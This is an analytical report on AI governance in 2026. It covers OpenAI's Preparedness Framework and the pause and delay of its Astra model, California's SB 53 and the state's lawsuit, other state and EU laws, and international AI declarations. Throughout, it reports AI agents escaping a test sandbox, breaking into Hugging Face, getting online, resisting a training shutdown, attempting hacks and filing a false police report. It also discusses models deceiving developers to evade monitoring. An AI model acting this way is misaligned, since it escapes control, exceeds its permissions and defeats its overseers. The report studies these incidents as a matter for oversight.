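During the pause, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not attribute either the pause or the delay to a model crossing a new capability threshold.

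### A rewrite without a new text

In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a new version since.

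OpenAI has published descriptions of its current practices. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A framework that would formally require this was still in preparation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Training now takes place without internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short of its standards.

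OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it keep training until it finds that a model is, or soon will be, dangerously capable. Under the newer approach, it should stop unless it can show that continuing is safe enough. This is stricter in principle, because uncertainty becomes a reason to stop. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and the company itself decides whether its evidence is good enough.

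The newer approach may also be harder for outsiders to enforce. Johnson could compare the July break-in with a published definition and argue that OpenAI had crossed the threshold. But outsiders cannot easily tell when an internal safety argument has failed, and they learned of September's failure because OpenAI disclosed it. Until the company replaces the 2025 framework, the instruction to "halt further development" presumably still applies.

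### What counts as a halt

The framework does not specify which work has to stop. On a broad reading, OpenAI must stop everything that makes a Critical model more capable until strong enough safeguards are in place. This is probably how most people would understand a promise to halt development. Another passage supports this reading by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

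On a narrow reading, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, or decided what they must be. The company announced its concern about Astra and its stricter security requirements on the same day, so such a halt would have ended almost as soon as it began. Each piece of work could then resume once it met the requirements.

OpenAI's conduct was closer to the narrow reading. In its August statements, it never said that all development of Astra had stopped, and on 18 August it reported that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements. The company could also argue that the duty to halt did not apply until it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, which it announced only on 1 September, after restarting the large run. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, so OpenAI could not have waited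 for confirmation before adding them.

| Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest | Only on the narrow reading |
| Have adequate safeguards during development | Added isolation and monitoring, but an agent still got online in September | Partly |
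| Have adequate safeguards before release | Judged its own safeguards sufficient | Yes, by its own judgement |
| Publish test results and the reasoning behind a release | Published a system card that included weaknesses | Yes |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite, but released Astra without one | No |
| Acknowledge publicly any lowering of safeguards because of a rival | Did not invoke the competitor clause in its statements on Astra | Not tested |

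The second row assumes that the model in the September incident was also Critical. This is likely, because OpenAI responded by pausing work on its most capable models.

### Did the commitment work?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept its commitment. It gave its own model the rating with the most demanding requirements, although its staff presumably felt some of the pressure towards a lower rating that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted both in the same month that Anthropic decided against a pause, and OpenAI apparently did not use its own competitor clause.

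A Critical rating may also advertise a model's power. CPO Magazine remarked that the summer's disclosures by several AI developers almost looked like a marketing campaign, but added that independent tests had since confirmed the danger. The lost training time was also a real setback, whatever publicity the rating brought.

The case that OpenAI narrowed its promise is that it wrote the new security requirements, decided which work met them and judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. It did not disclose what share of Astra's training had stopped, or when it would have released the model without the delay, so outsiders cannot calculate how much OpenAI gave up. The promise may also have had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because most companies would have tightened security after such an embarrassing break-in.

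The record supports something between the two. OpenAI did stop work that lacked the safeguards it considered necessary, even though stopping was expensive. But it interpreted its duty to halt much more narrowly than the wording suggests. This fits the third prediction, that promisors read unclear wording in their own favour.

The second prediction, that promisors weaken burdensome promises when those promises are about to constrain them, is harder to judge here. OpenAI began its rewrite just as the Critical rule started to matter, which fits the prediction. But most of the practices it has announced since then are stricter than before. Whether the rewrite weakens the promise will depend mainly on what the new framework requires at the Critical level.

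Outsiders may soon be better able to check OpenAI's decisions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They started too late to check the August and September decisions about Astra.

### What drove the pauses

The dates suggest that the July break-in, more than the written rule, caused the first pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week stop as already finished. If it was, it must have started by 4 August, before the company concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had also suspended some research immediately after the break-in.

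The written rule explains the restrictions on Astra better than the break-in does. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so OpenAI might have treated it like any other new model without a framework that tied safeguards to a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, although companies have an incentive to present such measures as precautions.

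A company can also slow down after an incident without such a rule. Anthropic no longer had a general promise to pause, but it suspended non-essential training after its own incidents, according to 北京商报.

Public attention and staff pressure probably mattered more in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that month. The discussion followed widely shared warnings from former researchers, several resignations and the disclosures about AI agents. OpenAI considered the September incident less severe than the July one, yet it paused a wider range of work. Outside pressure could explain the wider pause, but so could a lesson learned from July. Staff concerns affected GPT-6.1 Astra more directly, since OpenAI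 gave them as the reason for its delay.

Expected regulation is harder to separate from the rest. According to CPO Magazine, the incidents had renewed threats of government scrutiny. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. A company that expects new rules has a reason to show that it can restrain itself. But OpenAI was also asking for rules. In September it promised to support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* then urged governments to impose safety and security requirements.

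A shortage of computing power may also have made the September pause easier. Siddiqui notes that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training could have freed chips for paying customers, although there is no evidence that OpenAI used them this way. The shortage cannot explain the first pause, because Astra was not yet on sale.

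This sequence fits well with the sixth prediction, that incidents and the threat of regulation raise compliance for a time. OpenAI was still adding controls in November, so the effect has had little time to fade.

The framework's self-improvement threshold would be a harder test of the written rule. A model is Critical if, for example, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Halting at that point would mean giving up a large advantage over rivals, possibly with no break-in to make the danger obvious. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, accepts that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Keeping to such limits would probably hurt the company far more than the delays of 2026 did.

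## Laws that hold AI companies to their own frameworks

OpenAI was the only judge of whether it had kept its promise to halt work on a Critical model. Several new laws let governments help decide whether companies have kept such promises. The first, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and makes it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own published safety framework. Eleven months later, no company appears to have paid a penalty under it.

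### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. He signed SB 53 the next year, after legislators had softened it to overcome the industry's opposition, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction,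 committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules can still violate the law.

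Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised summaries once a year.

Companies may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These protections do not cover employees who go to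 the press.

Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it defines its thresholds but, like the Seoul commitments, lets the company choose them. The attorney general can hold a company only to what it has promised, even if that is little.

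SB 53 also lets a company change its framework at any time without a regulator's consent. The company must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. It could apparently weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish its justification three weeks later. SB 53 therefore does not bind companies the way Kydland and Prescott wanted to bind policymakers, with rules they could not reconsider.

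Earlier drafts were stricter. One version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, required annual outside audits of each developer's compliance from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require them. According to the California Legislature's analysis of later amendments, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally. This history supports the fourth of the six predictions, that giving promises legal force narrows them, but only indirectly, because a draft bill is not a promise.

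### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years before the ones California dropped would have begun. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, though, the auditors could report falsely, as Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

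The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in other ways. Signatories write their own risk tiers, as in California, but they must send their full frameworks to the European Commission. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it injures nobody.

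The European Commission has far more power than California's attorney general. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The fines compared with revenue

The smallest company that SB 53 fully covers has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than a day of its revenue. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

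A sanction this small adds little to the right side of the inequality C < p × S + R, even if detection is certain. If following its framework delayed a profitable model by a week, a large company would probably lose many times more than the fine.

The total fine could grow if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If each day of non-compliance were a separate violation, the fines for a year could reach $365 million. That would be almost three-quarters of the smallest covered company's annual revenue, but about half a percent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

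At the same rate, the EU's 3 percent would come to about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The actual ceiling would be lower for now, because the Commission bases it on the previous financial year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing fast. Even so, only the European fine is large enough to be comparable to the profit from releasing a model early. The power to take a model off the market matters even more, because it removes that profit.

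A state lawsuit can also hurt a company's reputation (R). A court finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be harder to dismiss than a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute, and customers or investors might act on it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

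The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had applied other safeguards, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. Those mainly address people who misuse a model, not a model that acts against its developer.

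OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it by treating a High rating as enough to trigger the extra safeguards. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that this model lacked that autonomy.

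OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan, which makes safeguards against such plans less urgent. But OpenAI published this explanation with the model, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the original wording was ambiguous.

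Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that the model lacked autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. In its report on the model, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber ability, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. On autonomy, it treated the lack of clear evidence as a reason not to add safeguards. The third prediction, that promisors read unclear wording in their own favour, fits the autonomy decision but not the cyber one.

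The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it would not protect the release itself if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not publicly resolved the complaint since, although it did take OpenAI to court over a different incident.

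### The attack that fell outside the law

According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' July break-in at Hugging Face because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The statute also requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring or controls, even without any injury, if the model's conduct shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. The state could therefore have argued that the incident was reportable, but it would have had to show deception as well as a break-in. The EU code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better fit, although it is less clear how that duty applies to models still in testing.

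Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was unfinished. The incident also shows that the detection step depends heavily on companies' willingness to disclose their failures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures by then, but other developers may have had failures they did not disclose.

### California's lawsuit

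California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

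California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. These allegations have not been tested at trial.

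SB 53 was written to punish AI companies that break their own safety policies, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still serve as one ground for a claim.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework can be fined but not ordered to start following it. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests new models could cost the company far more than $1 million.

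OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also cited the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July. Its rivals have had similar incidents, but that does not show whether OpenAI's public assurances were accurate.

Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, so some have also turned to the unfair competition law. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for a nonprofit worried about future disasters.

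New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in the four months since it gained the power to do so.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a framework and follow it | Manage severe risks, usually by following the code |
| Complaints | Staff and the public can report; only the attorney general can seek the fine | Companies that build on a model, and a scientific panel, can alert the Commission |
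| Measurement | Developers' own tests, with confidential summaries for the state | Developers' tests and outside assessors; the Commission can run its own |
| Decisions | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's court |
| Cost | Reporting, plus whatever the company's own framework demands | The same, plus outside assessment in many cases |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of a model |
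| Result | Frameworks published; no known fine | No known fine since powers began in August 2026 |

### Separate frameworks for legal purposes

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to these laws by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explained that Anthropic would use the new framework for legal purposes and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew the voluntary policy's promise to pause.

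OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU code requires.

The companies' stated reason is sensible, since California and the EU ask for particular information in particular terms and a voluntary policy has other purposes. But keeping the documents separate also reduces legal risk. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so each ambitious promise in its SB 53 framework is one it could be penalised for breaking. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would now find it harder to bring the kind of case the Midas Project wanted.

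A court might treat parts of OpenAI's voluntary framework as binding, because the legal document says the two frameworks together set out the company's practices and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how it makes release decisions. The ban on misleading statements also covers everything a company tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains it.

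### Did legal force narrow the promises?

OpenAI's two documents differ most on what happens before a model is released.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Areas | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | These, plus nuclear and radiological threats, manipulation and loss of control |
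| Release | Only with adequate safeguards for High and Critical models | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Development | Halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt |
| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | No such clause |

The highest cyber tier in the legal framework has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the voluntary one, so Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, would presumably belong there. But the legal framework omits the voluntary framework's duty to halt development of a Critical model. It allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that development should otherwise stop, but it never commits OpenAI to stopping.

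OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where a model might get around oversight. Outside experts "may" help with assessments, but OpenAI does not promise to involve them.

One can reasonably argue that nothing was lost. The Preparedness Framework still exists, and OpenAI says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the Preparedness Framework, and has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements because a rival has done so. It also commits OpenAI to publish its reasons for any material change, which SB 53 would require anyway.

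Keeping the documents separate may even have protected the more ambitious one, the Preparedness Framework. If SB 53 had applied to it, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reason to delete the promise to halt. Without that promise, the public would have had no written standard for judging the company's conduct over Astra.

The evidence partly supports the fourth prediction. The binding promises cover more risks than the voluntary ones, but they omit the promise most likely to delay a valuable model, which is the promise to halt. It is less clear that the law caused this, because SB 53 never required such a promise and Anthropic gave other reasons for withdrawing its own. The small fine is also a weak explanation for so much legal caution. The EU's larger fine and the prospect of losing in court explain it better.

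OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025 but has since asked California to make it stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, the company called for mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. This reversal goes against the fourth prediction but fits the sixth, that incidents raise compliance for a time.

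OpenAI had already begun paying for such monitoring, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost rivals that had not. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect established companies from newer competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that small companies often cannot absorb the costs of regulation. The $500 million threshold would exempt most of them unless legislators lowered it.

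## International declarations on AI safety

California and the European Union can regulate the companies that do business there, but no treaty limits frontier AI worldwide. Governments have signed declarations instead, and the five main ones since 2023 are all soft law. None lets anyone file a complaint or names a body that could rule that a signatory has broken its commitments.

| Declaration | Who signed | Who stayed out | Deadline for a safety measure | Follow-up |
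|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | None | More summits and a scientific report |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit | Safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | US, UK | None | A platform for public-interest AI |
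| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | None | Voluntary cooperation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | None | A shared store of test results |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government (2023) called the resulting declaration a world first because the United States and China had both agreed to it. In its strongest phrase, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that developers of unusually powerful AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". But the governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, so a company that published nothing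 would not have violated the declaration.

A smaller group began more practical work on the summit's second day, when ten countries, the EU and ten AI businesses discussed government safety testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU signed a statement on the science of AI safety in Seoul the following May (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024).

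The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) followed a day later, and China did not join it. Ministers said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be "severe without appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. This was the most specific task governments took on in any of the five declarations, but the Paris summit ended without shared thresholds. The companies that had signed the separate Seoul commitments continued to set their own.

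In Paris the hosts, France and India, turned the agenda towards access to AI and its benefits, with safety as one aim among many. Participants said they had "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest", in the version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). One was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Business Standard counted 58 countries among the signatories, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number at 61.

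The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A firmer text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have made the United States even less willing.

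A year later in New Delhi, both countries and China signed a declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, lists its seven pillars, including economic growth, science and secure AI systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. The best-known line expresses the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and the closest the preamble comes to an instruction is a call for "further international cooperation" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Endorsements later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

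Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern of declarations attracting more signatures as they require less. But the declarations' subject had also changed. Many of the governments that signed in Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developers and care more about access to AI than about restraining it.

### The Paris Call

By the autumn of 2026, the incidents at OpenAI and other companies had made safety a top priority again. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, though France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

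The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch and French versions include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

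The signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is the firmest wording in the five declarations, but its force depends on which standards those authorities have established or recognized. The United States has no federal law setting such standards, so the promise requires little of OpenAI or Anthropic there.

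The developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This promise is easier to check, but it may not have changed much. OpenAI had struggled to stop a runaway training job in September, which gave it a strong reason to build a better shutdown mechanism whether or not it signed a commitment in Paris.

Other passages allow wide discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, but set no start date. They recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could in time give insiders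 a way to complain.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limit on risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul set out to find one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

### What came out of the summits

The clearest results are institutions and publications. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and commissioned a report on the state of the science from the researcher Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. In Seoul, leaders declared their support for such institutes, and South Korea pledged to create one. KEI's *Major Commitments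 Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* also records plans for the institutes to meet in San Francisco, which they did in November 2024.

The summits were only partly responsible for the AI safety institutes. Britain's institute grew out of an existing government taskforce on frontier AI. South Korea is a better example of a summit's influence, since it was about to host one and had a reason to prepare an announcement.

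Governments have also changed the purpose of some of these bodies and dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its organisation the AI Security Institute and focused its work on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing has continued, however, and the British government recently set aside another £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defence.

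Separately, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under its Hiroshima process. As part of the same process, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since run a reporting system in which companies answer questions about their own risk management. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so the system has the same weakness as the chemical industry's self-assessments under Responsible Care.

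It is much harder to find a model that a company built or released differently because of a declaration. The best evidence comes from the institutes' testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The outside testing made the product safer, but OpenAI had allowed it voluntarily, the flaws were quick to fix, and nobody had to decide whether to hold back a model.

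This fits the first and fifth predictions. Governments kept the promises that were easy to keep and check, such as founding an institute or publishing a report, and left the thresholds unfinished. Any wider influence the declarations had is very difficult to trace, because no government had agreed to measure changes in companies' conduct.

### How well governments keep summit promises

Nobody regularly scores compliance with the AI summits, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has done this for G7 summits for decades. After each one, its analysts select some of the leaders' commitments and look for relevant action by each member before the next summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for acting against the promise. They then convert the average to a percentage:

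compliance = 50 × (average score + 1).

The long-run average compliance score is roughly 75 percent, but partial compliance counts as 50 percent. Members that fully kept half of their promises and only partly kept the other half would therefore score 75 percent.

Governments can also score well by promising little, which is Downs and colleagues' objection to compliance figures in general. The scores do not separate what a government did because of the summit from what it had already planned. They also depend on which commitments the analysts choose, since a summit can produce hundreds and the analysts assess only a fraction.

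A high score is therefore good evidence that governments act in line with what they announce, but not that the announcements change anything. The method would probably give nearly every government a high score on Bletchley, because affirming that developers have a responsibility is easy. Scores on the Seoul thresholds would be lower, so Bletchley would look like the more successful declaration even though the ministers in Seoul attempted something more useful.

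### The proposals of November 2026

Two new proposals came within a week of each other. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes the request more cautiously, as a call to begin discussions.

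Guterres gave the UN Security Council more detail the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wants common baselines for frontier systems, accountability for the companies that build them, and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. His plan would build on two existing UN bodies: a scientific panel and a forum where every country can discuss AI governance. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and by late November the UN had not chosen his successor, who would have to carry out the plan.

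On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

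The table compares the Paris Call and the two proposals with the seven features used earlier to compare commitments.

| Feature | Paris Call | Manchester Compact (proposed) | UN framework (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Partly, on shutdown mechanisms | Not yet; draft standards promised | Not yet; baselines to be agreed |
| Able complainant | Partly, through whistleblower channels | None announced | None announced |
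| Independent measurement | Where "appropriate" | Yes | Yes |
| Outside decision and sanction | Only where national law provides them | None announced | Oversight, but no announced sanction |
| Money and capacity | Technical cooperation | Britain offers its institute's expertise | No dedicated fund announced |
| Rivals bound | No | Only if the US and China agree | Only if the US and China agree |
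| Promisor cannot amend alone | No | Not settled | Not settled |

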